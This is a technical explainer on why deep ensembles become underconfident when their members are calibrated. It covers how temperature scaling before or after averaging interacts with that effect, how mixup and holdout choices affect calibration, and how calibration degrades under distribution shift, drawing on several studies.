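An ensemble sometimes has a better NLL and Brier score than its individual members but a worse calibration error. This happens because averaging makes predictions less confident, which improves calibration if the members are overconfident and worsens it if they are already calibrated. Temperature scaling can correct this, but how well it works depends on whether the developer applies it before or after averaging and which data they use to fit the temperature.

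### Why averaging lowers confidence

The entropy of an ensemble's prediction exceeds its members' average entropy by an amount that measures their disagreement, so the ensemble is less certain than its members are on average wherever they disagree. This happens because entropy is a concave function of the probabilities. Each of its terms, $-p_k \log p_k$, curves downward, so its value at the average of two points is at least the average of its values at those points.

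Wu and Gales prove a similar result for confidence. When an ensemble classifies a photo as a dog, its confidence is the average of its members' probabilities for "dog". Each member's probability for "dog" is at most the largest probability it gives to any class, so the ensemble's confidence can't exceed the members' average confidence. Now suppose that each member is calibrated, so its average confidence equals its accuracy. If the ensemble is more accurate than its members are on average, which is the usual reason for building one, then its accuracy must be higher than its average confidence, and the ensemble isn't calibrated.

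These inequalities give the direction of the effect but not its size. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, worked out the size for a yes/no outcome $y$, which is 1 or 0. They define the deviation from calibration of a model that gives "yes" the probability $p$ as

$$\text{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[(y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\right]$$

The first term is the model's actual squared error. The second is the squared error it would make on average if $p$ were the true chance of "yes". DC is zero for a calibrated model, positive when the errors are larger than the probabilities imply (overconfidence) and negative when they are smaller (underconfidence). Like ECE, it can be zero for a miscalibrated model because errors in opposite directions cancel.

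Let the members' probabilities be $p_1, \dots, p_M$ with weights $w_i$ that sum to one, and let $\bar p = \sum_i w_i p_i$. The variance of the members' probabilities for one input is $V = \sum_i w_i p_i^2 - \bar p^2$. Expanding the squares shows how each term of DC changes. In the squared error, the parts $y^2$ and $-2yp_i$ are the same before and after averaging, which leaves

$$\sum_i w_i (y-p_i)^2 - (y-\bar p)^2 = \sum_i w_i p_i^2 - \bar p^2 = V$$

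In the implied error, the linear part $p_i$ is also unaffected, so

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) - \sum_i w_i p_i(1-p_i) = V$$

Averaging therefore lowers the actual error by $V$ and raises the implied error by $V$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{DC}(\bar p) = \sum_i w_i\,\text{DC}(p_i) - 2\,\mathbb{E}[V]$$

Rahaman and Thiery give this identity with $2V$ written as $\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j (p_i - p_j)^2$. If every member is calibrated, the ensemble's DC is $-2\,\mathbb{E}[V]$, so the ensemble is underconfident whenever two members differ. If the members are overconfident, averaging reduces their overconfidence, but the ensemble becomes underconfident if $2\,\mathbb{E}[V]$ exceeds their average DC.

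The identity also implies that the effect grows with the number of members. With equal weights, $2\,\mathbb{E}[V]$ is $(M-1)/M$ times the average squared difference between two distinct members. That factor is 0.50 for two members, 0.75 for four, 0.88 for eight and 0.93 for fifteen. When Rahaman and Thiery trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, ECE rose from 7.3% for one network to 12.4% for four, 13.4% for eight and 13.9% for fifteen. These increases of 5.1, 6.1 and 6.6 points are nearly proportional to the factors for four, eight and fifteen members, although ECE and DC are different measures. The Brier score improved throughout, from 0.464 to 0.432.

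### Two calibrated members and an underconfident average

An example with two bits, $a$ and $b$, shows the effect without any training. The bits are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The true chance of class 1 is 0.95 if both bits are 1, 0.5 if they differ and 0.05 if both are 0. Member 1 gets only $a$ as input and member 2 gets only $b$. When $a$ is 1, $b$ is 1 half the time, so the chance of class 1 given $a = 1$ is (0.95 + 0.5)/2 = 0.725. Member 1 outputs 0.725 when $a$ is 1 and 0.275 when $a$ is 0, so it is perfectly calibrated. Member 2 does the same with $b$.

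| Bits $(a, b)$ | True chance of class 1 | Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Average after $T \approx 0.33$ | True chance after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.95 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.275 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.275 | 0.725 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0, 0) | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

On the half of inputs where the bits match, the ensemble's confidence is 0.725 and its accuracy is 0.95. On the other half, both are 0.5. ECE is therefore 0.5 × 0.225 = 0.1125, compared with zero for each member. The ensemble still has the better NLL, 0.532 against 0.588, because it separates the predictable inputs from the unpredictable ones, which the individual members can't do.

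The members disagree only when the bits differ, and the average of 0.5 is then exactly right. When they agree, the average is underconfident. Each member has separate evidence for the same class, and the two pieces together justify more confidence than either alone, but averaging 0.725 and 0.725 still gives 0.725.

Applying a single temperature after averaging fixes this. The logit of 0.725 is 0.969 and the logit of 0.95 is 2.944, so dividing the logits by $T = 0.969/2.944 \approx 0.33$ turns 0.725 into 0.95 and 0.275 into 0.05. A prediction of 0.5 stays at 0.5 because its logit is zero. ECE falls to zero and NLL to 0.446.

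Suppose the sensors that read the bits deteriorate and misread each one 28% of the time. When both readings are 1, the chance of class 1 drops from 0.95 to 0.70, and when both are 0 it rises from 0.05 to 0.30. The recalibrated ensemble still predicts 0.95 and 0.05, so it is badly overconfident. Its ECE is 0.125 and its NLL is 0.814, worse than the 0.693 from always predicting 0.5. The ensemble without a temperature has an ECE of 0.0125 and an NLL of 0.653. It is nearly calibrated only because its earlier underconfidence happens to offset the lost accuracy, and a larger shift would make it overconfident too. The best temperature for the new conditions is 1.14, which softens the predictions, whereas the old one sharpened them.

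### Scaling before or after averaging

A developer with a trained ensemble and some held-out labels has four options. In the formulas below, $z_m$ is member $m$'s vector of logits.

| Procedure | Prediction | How the developer fits the temperature |
|---|---|---|
| No scaling | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{softmax}(z_m)$ | None |
| Scale each member | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{softmax}(z_m/T_m)$ | Each $T_m$ minimises the NLL of member $m$ alone |
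| One joint temperature | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{softmax}(z_m/T)$ | One $T$ minimises the NLL of the average |
| Average, then scale | $\text{softmax}(\log \bar p / T)$ | One $T$ minimises the NLL of the result |

The last formula uses the logarithm of the averaged probabilities because the ensemble has no logits of its own. The formula is equivalent to raising each averaged probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one.

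Rahaman and Thiery compared three of these on CIFAR-100 with networks trained on all 50,000 images:

| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members, unscaled | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Ensemble of unscaled members | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Members, each scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Ensemble of scaled members | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 | 0.331 |
| Average, then scale | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 | 0.303 |

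The first two rows are the usual evidence that ensembles improve calibration. But even here, averaging made some predictions underconfident. The members' average confidence was at most 70.8 + 9.8 = 80.6%, and averaging cannot raise it, so the ensemble's average confidence was at most 2.2 points above its accuracy. Its ECE of 5.9% must therefore include some underconfidence. Rahaman and Thiery also report that the best temperature after averaging was below 1 in all their experiments, so their ensembles always needed sharpening.

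Calibrating the members before averaging makes the ensemble much worse calibrated. The scaled members' average confidence was at most 72.9% and the ensemble's accuracy was 78.4%, so its ECE would have been at least 5.5% even if averaging had not lowered confidence. The measured ECE was 13.2%, more than twice that minimum. Choosing by ECE alone would favor a single scaled network, at 2.1%, over any of the ensembles, although its NLL and Brier score are far worse.

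A joint temperature avoids the problem by leaving the members slightly overconfident, so that their average is approximately calibrated. In the two-bit example, a joint temperature of 0.33 makes each member output 0.95 when it is right 72.5% of the time, and the average is perfectly calibrated. Rahaman and Thiery found that using a joint temperature and scaling after averaging performed about equally well, and they recommend scaling after averaging because it is simpler. Replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean did not consistently improve results. More flexible recalibration, with a separate parameter for each class, overfitted their small validation sets.

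Scaling after averaging never changes the predicted class, while scaling the members before averaging can, because it changes how much each one contributes. However, after the average is scaled, subtracting the members' entropy from the ensemble's no longer measures disagreement. When both bits are 1, the members' entropy is 0.588 nats and the scaled ensemble's is 0.199, which would give an impossible disagreement of −0.39. Disagreement should be computed from the members and their unscaled average.

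Wu and Gales confirm the order effect on CIFAR-100, where ensembles of individually calibrated DenseNets, ResNets and LeNets were all underconfident. The choice of recalibration objective also matters. Wu and Gales fitted temperatures to minimise ECE rather than NLL, and for one of the DenseNet ensembles, scaling after averaging cut ECE from 2.5% to 1.8% but raised NLL from 0.670 to 0.685. Using a separate temperature for each of six confidence bands lowered ECE further for two of the four architectures and slightly raised it for the other two.

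Rahaman and Thiery also claim that scaling the average helps detect unfamiliar classes. They trained on CIFAR-10 and measured entropy on CIFAR-100 classes that look different from the CIFAR-10 ones. The gap between the median entropies of unfamiliar and familiar images was 0.342 for single networks, 0.359 for the unscaled ensemble and 0.521 after scaling the average. This is weak evidence of better detection, because sharpening can widen the gap without improving how well entropy ranks unfamiliar images above familiar ones. For example, if a two-class model has a confidence of 0.8 on a familiar input and 0.6 on an unfamiliar one, the entropies differ by 0.17, and a temperature of 0.5 widens the difference to 0.39. But with two classes, temperature never changes which of two inputs has the higher entropy, so AUROC stays the same. With ten classes the ranking can change somewhat, and comparing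 AUROC before and after scaling would show whether it improved.

### Calibrated members in El Niño forecasts

Deep networks trained for accuracy are often overconfident, which may be why early studies mostly saw ensembles improve calibration. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes (2025) worked with members that were already calibrated. They trained ensembles of 100 networks on climate-model simulations to forecast the El Niño cycle from one to 24 months ahead. Each forecast assigns probabilities to four classes, from La Niña to El Niño. Averaged over all forecast lengths, each ensemble beat all its members on accuracy, NLL and Brier score, but its ECE was worse than that of almost all of them.

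The underconfidence was concentrated in short-range forecasts. Up to about three months ahead, the ensembles were more accurate than their best member but had worse NLL and Brier scores. Part of the problem came from training one network on all forecast lengths, since the noisier long-range targets interfered with the short-range ones. When McAfee and Barnes trained separate ensembles of ten for single forecast lengths, the ensembles beat all their members on every score but were still underconfident. Scaling after averaging, with one temperature for each forecast length, brought the ensembles' ECE into the range of their members'.

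### Training on softened labels

Training methods can also make the members underconfident before averaging. Mixup, a common example, replaces each training image with a blend of two images and labels the blend in the same proportions, such as 70% cat and 30% truck. The network learns to spread its probability between classes, so it can be underconfident on ordinary test photographs, which are not blended. Rahaman and Thiery describe this mismatch as a shift between training and test data that the augmentation creates.

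Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, found that mixup and averaging both reduce confidence. Each is meant to correct the same overconfidence, so applying both makes the predictions underconfident. Label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of every label to the other classes, had the same effect, especially at strengths of 0.2 or more. They tested ensembles of four on clean images and on images with 15 kinds of corruption at five severities. The table gives ECE for each.

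| Training of the members | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 corrupted | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.8% | 9.8% | 2.1% | 13.8% |
| Mixup | 6.2% | 8.0% | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| Class-adjusted mixup | 1.9% | 4.4% | 5.2% | 8.6% |
| AugMix | 0.6% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 6.7% |

Mixup made calibration far worse on clean images and better on corrupted ones. This matches the two-bit example, where the model was underconfident on familiar data, so accuracy could fall some way before it became overconfident. Wen and colleagues proposed class-adjusted mixup as a remedy. After each training epoch, it compares accuracy with confidence for each class on validation data and applies mixup only to the classes where the model is overconfident. These were cats and dogs much more often than cars and ships. This undid much of the harm to calibration, but not all of it. AugMix, which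 mixes distorted copies of one image and keeps that image's label, did better in every column, though on clean CIFAR-100 it was still worse than standard training. Adding temperature scaling to class-adjusted mixup improved ECE on clean images but not on corrupted ones.

A result from Rahaman and Thiery seems to contradict that last finding. They trained 30 networks with strong mixup on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images with Gaussian noise. Single networks had an ECE of 6.6%, the unscaled ensemble 15.1%, and the ensemble with a temperature applied after averaging 1.65%. The temperature also lowered the ensemble's NLL from 1.145 to 1.059. Mixup explains most of this, because it had already made the members underconfident. Averaging made them more so, and the noise was too mild to remove the underconfidence. The ensemble was about 70% accurate on clean images and 64.6% accurate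 on noisy ones, so a temperature that sharpened the clean predictions was still roughly right. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the mixup ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell further, from 97% on clean images to an average of 83% over many corruptions. Rahaman and Thiery's result, from one kind of noise at one mild strength, is therefore weak evidence about larger shifts.

### Tuning the members for the ensemble

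If the best members for an ensemble are slightly overconfident, tuning each network as though it would be used alone is a mistake. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) measured how much individual tuning hurts the ensemble on four kinds of data: CIFAR-10 images, graphs of chemical compounds, forest cover records and news articles. Their ensembles had four networks for the first two and eight for the others. For each setting, they compared the value that minimised the validation loss of individual networks with the value that minimised the loss of the averaged prediction.

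With weight decay, which penalises large weights to limit overfitting, the ensemble preferred a weaker setting in three of the four tasks. The gains were small and uneven:

- On CIFAR-10, ECE fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, with no significant change in error.
- On the chemical graphs, error fell from 19.2% to 18.5% and ECE stayed at 3.4%. The members' own ECE got worse, from 4.2% to 5.1%, as the theory would lead one to expect.
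- On forest cover, error fell from 3.31% to 3.16%, while ECE rose from 0.1% to 0.4%.
- On news articles, both criteria chose the same value.

Tuning weight decay for the ensemble requires training a whole ensemble for every candidate value, so Fredsgaard and Schmidt suggest starting from the best value for a single network and trying slightly lower ones. The clearest benefit came from early stopping, which ends training once validation loss stops improving. Basing this decision on the ensemble's loss rather than each network's own let the networks train longer and consistently lowered the ensemble's error and NLL. Temperature scaling afterward added no significant improvement.

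They found a joint temperature preferable to individual ones for temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10, scaling each member separately improved the members' ECE but worsened the ensemble's. The joint temperature improved ECE on three tasks, often modestly, but could worsen it on the chemical graphs.

All this needs data that no member has trained on, which costs training examples. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared three ways of setting it aside. In a shared holdout, every member leaves out the same data, so the developer can score the full ensemble on it. In a disjoint holdout, each member leaves out a different part, so every example trains most of the members, but no example is new to all of them and the developer can't score the ensemble at all. Their own proposal is an overlapping holdout. The members form a ring, and each leaves out two blocks of data, sharing one with each neighbour. A developer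 can then score pairs of neighbours on the block that neither has seen. (By the identity above, a pair loses only two thirds as much confidence as four members do, so a temperature fitted to pairs will tend to sharpen a full ensemble too little.)

A shared holdout of 1–5% of the data usually worked best. On CIFAR-10, the unscaled ensemble's error rose from 4.08% with a 1% shared holdout to 4.65% with a 20% one, because the larger holdout left fewer images for training. With a 20% overlapping holdout, the error was 4.51%. Holdouts with very few examples are worse. With 1% of the chemical graphs held out, about 33 examples, individual temperatures raised the ensemble's error from 19% to 31%, and a joint temperature raised it to 25%.

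### Choosing validation data when shift is expected

A temperature corrects the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the data used to fit it, and shift changes that gap. The gap varies even within the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. Rahaman and Thiery sorted the test images by their distance from the nearest training image, measured using features from a network trained without labels. Predictions became less certain with distance, but overconfidence still grew. A single temperature is therefore a compromise between nearby and distant inputs, and it fits less well when a shift brings in more distant ones.

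The best validation set is labelled data from the conditions of use. A few hundred labelled examples from a new hospital or camera will probably give a better temperature than thousands from the old one, as long as no ensemble member trained on them. Fitting a single temperature doesn't take much data, but 50 examples are too few. When Rahaman and Thiery refitted it on 100 different validation sets of that size, the ensemble's ECE on clean CIFAR-10 averaged 3.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. Training data can't replace a validation set, because networks fit it much better than new data. Rahaman and Thiery tried fitting the temperature on training data, with and without extra augmentation, and got no satisfactory results.

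If the condition is known for every prediction, the developer can fit a separate temperature for each condition, as McAfee and Barnes did for each forecast length. They fitted these temperatures to simulated climate from 1850 to 1949, the same period on which they checked calibration. From about 2040 onwards, the simulated warming changed how the ocean and winds vary, and the members' forecasts got worse at all lengths. Disagreement among the members rose, but for forecasts more than about ten months ahead, the average entropy of their individual predictions fell, so the members became slightly more confident as their forecasts got worse. Temperatures fitted to the earlier period can't correct for this.

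Without labels from the new conditions, a developer has to choose which calibration error to accept. Ovadia and colleagues' benchmark showed in 2019 that a temperature fitted to familiar data stops helping as shift grows. A fitted temperature below 1 also removes underconfidence that would have partly offset the drop in accuracy. A cautious developer who expects a substantial shift could leave such an ensemble unscaled and accept underconfidence on familiar inputs. If the fitted temperature is above 1, the ensemble is overconfident even on familiar data, so softening its predictions is safer with or without shift.

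The developer can also imitate the shift, for example by adding blur and noise to validation images, and fit the temperature to a mixture of clean and degraded ones. This depends on guessing the kind and severity of the shift, and it reduces overconfidence on shifted inputs by making the ensemble underconfident on familiar ones. With equal numbers of familiar and shifted inputs in the two-bit example, the true chance of class 1 when both readings are 1 averages 0.825, and the best single temperature is 0.63. The ensemble then looks perfectly calibrated on the mixture, but when the bits match, its confidence is 0.125 too low on familiar inputs and 0.125 too high on shifted ones.

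## How calibration degrades as shift grows

The two-bit ensemble became overconfident after the shift because its accuracy fell while its probabilities stayed the same. Researchers have measured this effect in trained networks, usually by degrading test images in steps. For nearly every method they have tried, calibration gets worse as the shift grows. Deep ensembles usually lose less calibration than single networks, but they don't necessarily stay calibrated.

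In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on clean images and on images corrupted at the most severe of five levels.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | Accuracy, severity 5 | ECE, severity 5 | NLL, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | 55.8% | 0.323 | 2.545 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 2.054 |
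| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 57.5% | 0.206 | 1.682 |

At severity 5, the ensemble had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the three methods, about a third below the single network's. It was slightly less accurate than dropout, so accuracy can't explain why it was better calibrated than dropout, though it might explain its lead over single networks. But the ensemble's ECE had still risen from 0.007 to 0.206, too high for its probabilities to be read as frequencies. If all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence was 78% and it was right 57.5% of the time.

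The ensemble's probabilities were still useful. A model that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 has an NLL of 2.30, and the ensemble's NLL was well below that. The single network's NLL was higher than 2.30, so a user would have been better off ignoring its probabilities.

In the same table, the ensemble's ECE advantage over the single network grew in absolute terms, from 0.027 on clean images to 0.117 on corrupted ones, but shrank as a share of the single network's ECE, from about four fifths to about a third. Anyone reporting either figure should also give the ECE values.

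### The 2019 benchmark

Zamyatin and colleagues followed a protocol that Ovadia and colleagues set in 2019. The 2019 study used networks that were small by today's standards, but it covered more kinds of data than most later comparisons.

Ovadia and colleagues compared several ways of getting probabilities from an ordinary classifier. The simplest were a single network and the same network with a temperature fitted on validation data. They also tested Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble of ten members, and stochastic variational inference, a Bayesian method that learns a mean and a variance for each weight. They included versions of dropout and variational inference that need less computation because they treat only the last layer as random. On every dataset except ImageNet, they tuned each method's settings to maximise log-likelihood on held-out data.

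The image experiments used 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities, giving 80 corrupted versions each of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. The table summarises the results over those versions, a quarter of which scored worse than the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10: median ECE | CIFAR-10: upper quartile ECE | CIFAR-10: median Brier | ImageNet: median ECE | ImageNet: upper quartile ECE | ImageNet: median Brier |
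|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 |
| Single network with temperature | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.754 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 |

Temperature scaling did well at the median on CIFAR-10 but much less well on the harder corruptions. The developer chooses one temperature on clean data and divides every image's logits by it, whether the image is clean or blurred. An ensemble's correction depends on the input, because averaging lowers confidence more where the members disagree more, and they tend to disagree more on corrupted images. In Zamyatin and colleagues' tests, a measure of disagreement among members rose from 0.037 on clean images to 0.176 at severity 5.

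On ImageNet, the ensemble of ten stayed close to calibrated, with an ECE of at most about 0.05 on three quarters of the corrupted test sets. On CIFAR-10 its median ECE was similar, but its ECE was above 0.11 on 20 of the 80 test sets. An ensemble can therefore be nearly calibrated under moderate corruption but clearly overconfident under severe corruption, which the median does not show.

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's lower-quartile ECE, which reflects mild damage, was 0.031, higher than temperature scaling's 0.022 and dropout's 0.021. Ovadia and colleagues didn't apply a temperature to the ensemble, so its higher ECE may come from the underconfidence that averaging causes when the members are already nearly calibrated. Dropout also had a slightly lower median ECE than the ensemble, but its Brier score was clearly worse.

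Dropout on ImageNet shows why ECE should be reported with a proper scoring rule. Its median ECE was less than half the single network's, so its confidence matched its accuracy better. But its predictions were worse overall, with a median Brier score of 0.754 against 0.733.

The published tables can mislead a reader in two ways. The paper's formula for the Brier score divides by the number of classes, but the tables can't have been computed that way. With 1,000 classes, the divided score could never exceed 0.002, and the ImageNet values are around 0.7. They are on the same scale as the undivided formula given earlier. The rows for NLL on CIFAR-10 also appear to be in reverse order. The single network's NLL is 2.356 in the 25th-percentile row and 0.578 in the 75th-percentile row, but a percentile can't fall as its rank rises. With the labels swapped, the NLL on the harder corruptions is 2.356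 for the single network and 1.543 for the ensemble, which fits the other scores.

Ovadia and colleagues also tested whether the ensemble did better simply because ten networks have more capacity than one. They doubled the number of filters in the single CIFAR-10 network and in the dropout network, but neither became more accurate or better calibrated under medium or severe shift. This makes capacity an unlikely explanation, although the wider networks were still smaller than the ensemble. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the number of weights, while an ensemble of ten has ten times as many as a single network.

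Ensembles kept improving as members were added, up to 50, but about five members gave most of the gain. That agrees with the factor $(M-1)/M$ from the previous section, which is 0.80 for five members, 0.90 for ten and 0.98 for fifty.

### Where the 2019 ensembles fell short

Ovadia and colleagues rotated MNIST digits or moved them sideways by increasing amounts. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test set but by far the best Brier score under heavy shift, because it was less confident in general and less often confidently wrong. It did not have this advantage on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and it was hard to train on larger datasets. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that the ranking of methods on MNIST is a poor guide to their ranking on other datasets.

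The ensemble had mixed results on advertising data. The Criteo dataset has 37 million records, each with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, and the task is to predict whether a user will click an advertisement. Ovadia and colleagues replaced each categorical value with a random one, at a probability they raised in steps, to imitate categories that appear and disappear over time.

| Method on shifted Criteo data | Median ECE | Upper quartile ECE | Median Brier | Median NLL |
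|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.097 | 0.135 | 0.385 | 0.788 |
| Single network with temperature | 0.113 | 0.149 | 0.391 | 0.829 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.085 | 0.116 | 0.373 | 0.577 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.366 | 0.552 |

By ECE, the ensemble was no better calibrated than a single network, and dropout was better than both. Temperature scaling made calibration worse. The ensemble still had the best median Brier score and NLL, and for most levels of shift it was best at ranking likely clicks above unlikely ones. Once more than 60% of the categorical values were randomized, dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble.

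All these differences are small compared with the damage the shift did. About a quarter of the records are clicks, so always predicting that share would give a Brier score of about 0.38. At the median level of shift, the single network did no better than this and the ensemble only slightly better.

The remaining tests mixed familiar inputs with inputs from unknown classes. For text, Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on ten of the twenty topics in a collection of newsgroup posts, then added posts from the other ten topics, or sentences from an unrelated collection, to the test data. Ensembles gave the best accuracy at a given confidence threshold, and only they were consistently less certain about the unfamiliar topics. Temperature scaling added little uncertainty on those topics.

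The genomic test used the same design with bacteria. The classifiers learned ten classes from DNA sequences, reaching about 80% accuracy on them, and were then tested on a mixture that also included sequences from 60 other classes. The ensemble was again best by a clear margin, but fewer than 65% of its predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right, mainly because the mixture contained bacteria it had no correct label for. A user who sets a confidence threshold of 0.9 therefore also needs a way to detect such inputs.

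### Shifts that nobody simulated

Blurring a photograph changes it in one known way, whereas data from a new place or camera differ in many ways at once. Several studies have examined whether ensembles keep their advantage on such data.

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019), in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, trained networks only on computer-generated street scenes and tested them on real ones. One task was to label every pixel, for example as road or pedestrian, and the other was to estimate the distance to each point. The researchers compared ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout at several numbers of members and dropout samples, since earlier comparisons had fixed those numbers in advance. They measured calibration and how well the uncertainty estimates ranked the errors. Ensembles were consistently more reliable, and they recommended them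 as the new default. Because they compared only two methods, the results give little indication of how close either came to being calibrated on real streets.

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, used six datasets from WILDS, a collection of real shifts. The tasks included estimating poverty from satellite images, identifying animals in photographs from camera traps, and classifying online comments and product reviews. For all but the poverty task, they started from networks that someone had already trained on a similar task and fine-tuned them, which is how developers usually work with large networks. They also reported a signed version of ECE, which drops the absolute value:

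$$\text{sECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\left(\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\right)$$

A positive value means that the model is mostly underconfident and a negative one that it is mostly overconfident. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so Seligmann and colleagues always give the ordinary ECE too. They found that the two usually have nearly the same size, because most models err in one direction on nearly all their predictions. (Some papers subtract accuracy from confidence instead, which reverses the sign.)

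Several Bayesian methods describe the range of good weights around one trained network. The main finding was that running such a method several times from different starts and averaging the results generally improved both accuracy and calibration by a significant margin over a single run. A deep ensemble is the simplest version of this approach, since each run contributes a single set of weights.

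Seligmann and colleagues also found that a real-world shift can be smaller than the drop in performance suggests. On Camelyon17, another WILDS image dataset, much of the drop on the shifted data came from batch normalisation, a common network component that rescales a layer's signals using statistics from training, so they left the dataset out of their main comparison. Batch normalisation would affect every member of an ensemble in the same way, so the architecture needs checking even when predictions are averaged.

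### Confidence that does not follow accuracy

Under shift, trained networks usually make more mistakes with nearly unchanged confidence, as the two-bit ensemble did. Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, observed this in networks that outline brain tumours on MRI scans. The researchers degraded 271 held-out scans with noise, blur, uneven brightness and contrast changes. Under the strongest uneven brightness, a single network's overlap with the correct outline fell from 0.900 to 0.882 (1 is a perfect match). Its ECE rose by a quarter, from 0.077 to 0.096, while its average uncertainty rose by only about 5%.

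Shet and colleagues also trained three networks that differed only in their random seeds. Disagreement among the three rose by 23% under uneven brightness and 31% under blur, which they take as evidence that disagreement detects shift better than a single network's confidence does. The comparison slightly overstates the advantage because they measure disagreement as a variance. A 23% rise in variance corresponds to a rise of only about 11% in the typical spread of the members' probabilities, though that is still twice the single network's response.

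However, a signal that rises under shift doesn't make the probabilities right. On undamaged scans, averaging the three members reduced calibration error by only about 0.01 for each tumour region, and both the single network and the ensemble were overconfident. The simulated damage was also mild. On the challenge's official validation cases, the team's ensemble of five differently trained networks had an overlap 0.05 to 0.095 below the internal results, several times the drop under the worst simulated damage. The two figures come from different set-ups, but they suggest real variation between hospitals may be harsher than the simulated damage.

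The worst recent results come from satellite images. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven from ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. The researchers kept each encoder fixed, trained a small linear classifier on its features, and then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images.

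On clean images, satellite and ordinary encoders were equally accurate (about 84%) and equally well calibrated (ECE below 0.04). Average accuracy over all 16 encoders fell to 34% under moderate cloud (severity 3 of 5) and to 15% under the heaviest cloud. At severity 3, the average ECE was 0.40 for satellite encoders and 0.24 for ordinary ones. Almost every model was overconfident, and overconfidence increased as the corruption became more severe. Sensor noise had a worse effect than cloud, while motion blur had a much milder one.

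Lehmann and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the gap between the two groups. They found that image damage changed the satellite encoders' features less than the other encoders'. If damage barely changes the features, the classifier on top is unlikely to become much less confident. The evidence is a correlation across a few encoders, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, had stable features but was the least overconfident of all. The two groups also differ in architecture and size, so training on satellite images may not be the cause of the gap.

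The usual remedies did little. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images barely changed the ECE of the satellite encoders under moderate cloud, which was 0.403 with scaling and 0.400 without. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Under severe damage, dropping the 10% least confident predictions no longer raised accuracy on the rest, because confidence was as high on errors as on correct answers.

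Ensembles improved calibration somewhat under moderate cloud and inconsistently under heavier cloud. For Prithvi, one of the satellite encoders, an ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 at severity 3 but raised it by 0.027 at severity 5. These results may not apply to deep ensembles in the usual sense, because the five members of Lehmann and colleagues' ensembles were linear classifiers that all used the same encoder.

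### How different the members have to be

Training a linear classifier on fixed features has a single best loss, and runs from different random starts all converge towards it. Lehmann and colleagues' five members therefore probably ended up almost the same, and any weakness in the shared features affected all five. Their result is good evidence about ensembles of this kind, which take little compute to train and suit the way developers use large pretrained encoders, but weak evidence about ensembles that train a whole network for each member.

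BatchEnsemble, a method from 2020, shares weights in a different way. Each layer has one weight matrix $W$ for all members, and member $i$ has only two short vectors of its own, $r_i$ and $s_i$, which rescale it:

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^\top$$

The symbol $\circ$ means elementwise multiplication. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each extra member adds 2,000 parameters instead of a million. Zamyatin and colleagues point out that this allows only a vanishingly small fraction of the sets of weights that separately trained networks can reach.

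In their tests, BatchEnsemble behaved like a single network. Its ECE was 0.032 on clean CIFAR-10 and 0.308 at severity 5, close to the single network's 0.034 and 0.323. Disagreement among its members was 0.002 on clean images and 0.008 on corrupted ones, about a twentieth of the full ensemble's. In the small four-member networks they inspected on MNIST, the members' weights pointed in almost exactly the same direction and their predictions hardly differed.

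BatchEnsemble's inventors had reported stronger results. Zamyatin and colleagues think the difference is mostly due to scale, because the original experiments used larger networks and trained them for 250 to 375 epochs, compared with 75 in theirs. They haven't tested this, so their finding may not hold for larger networks.

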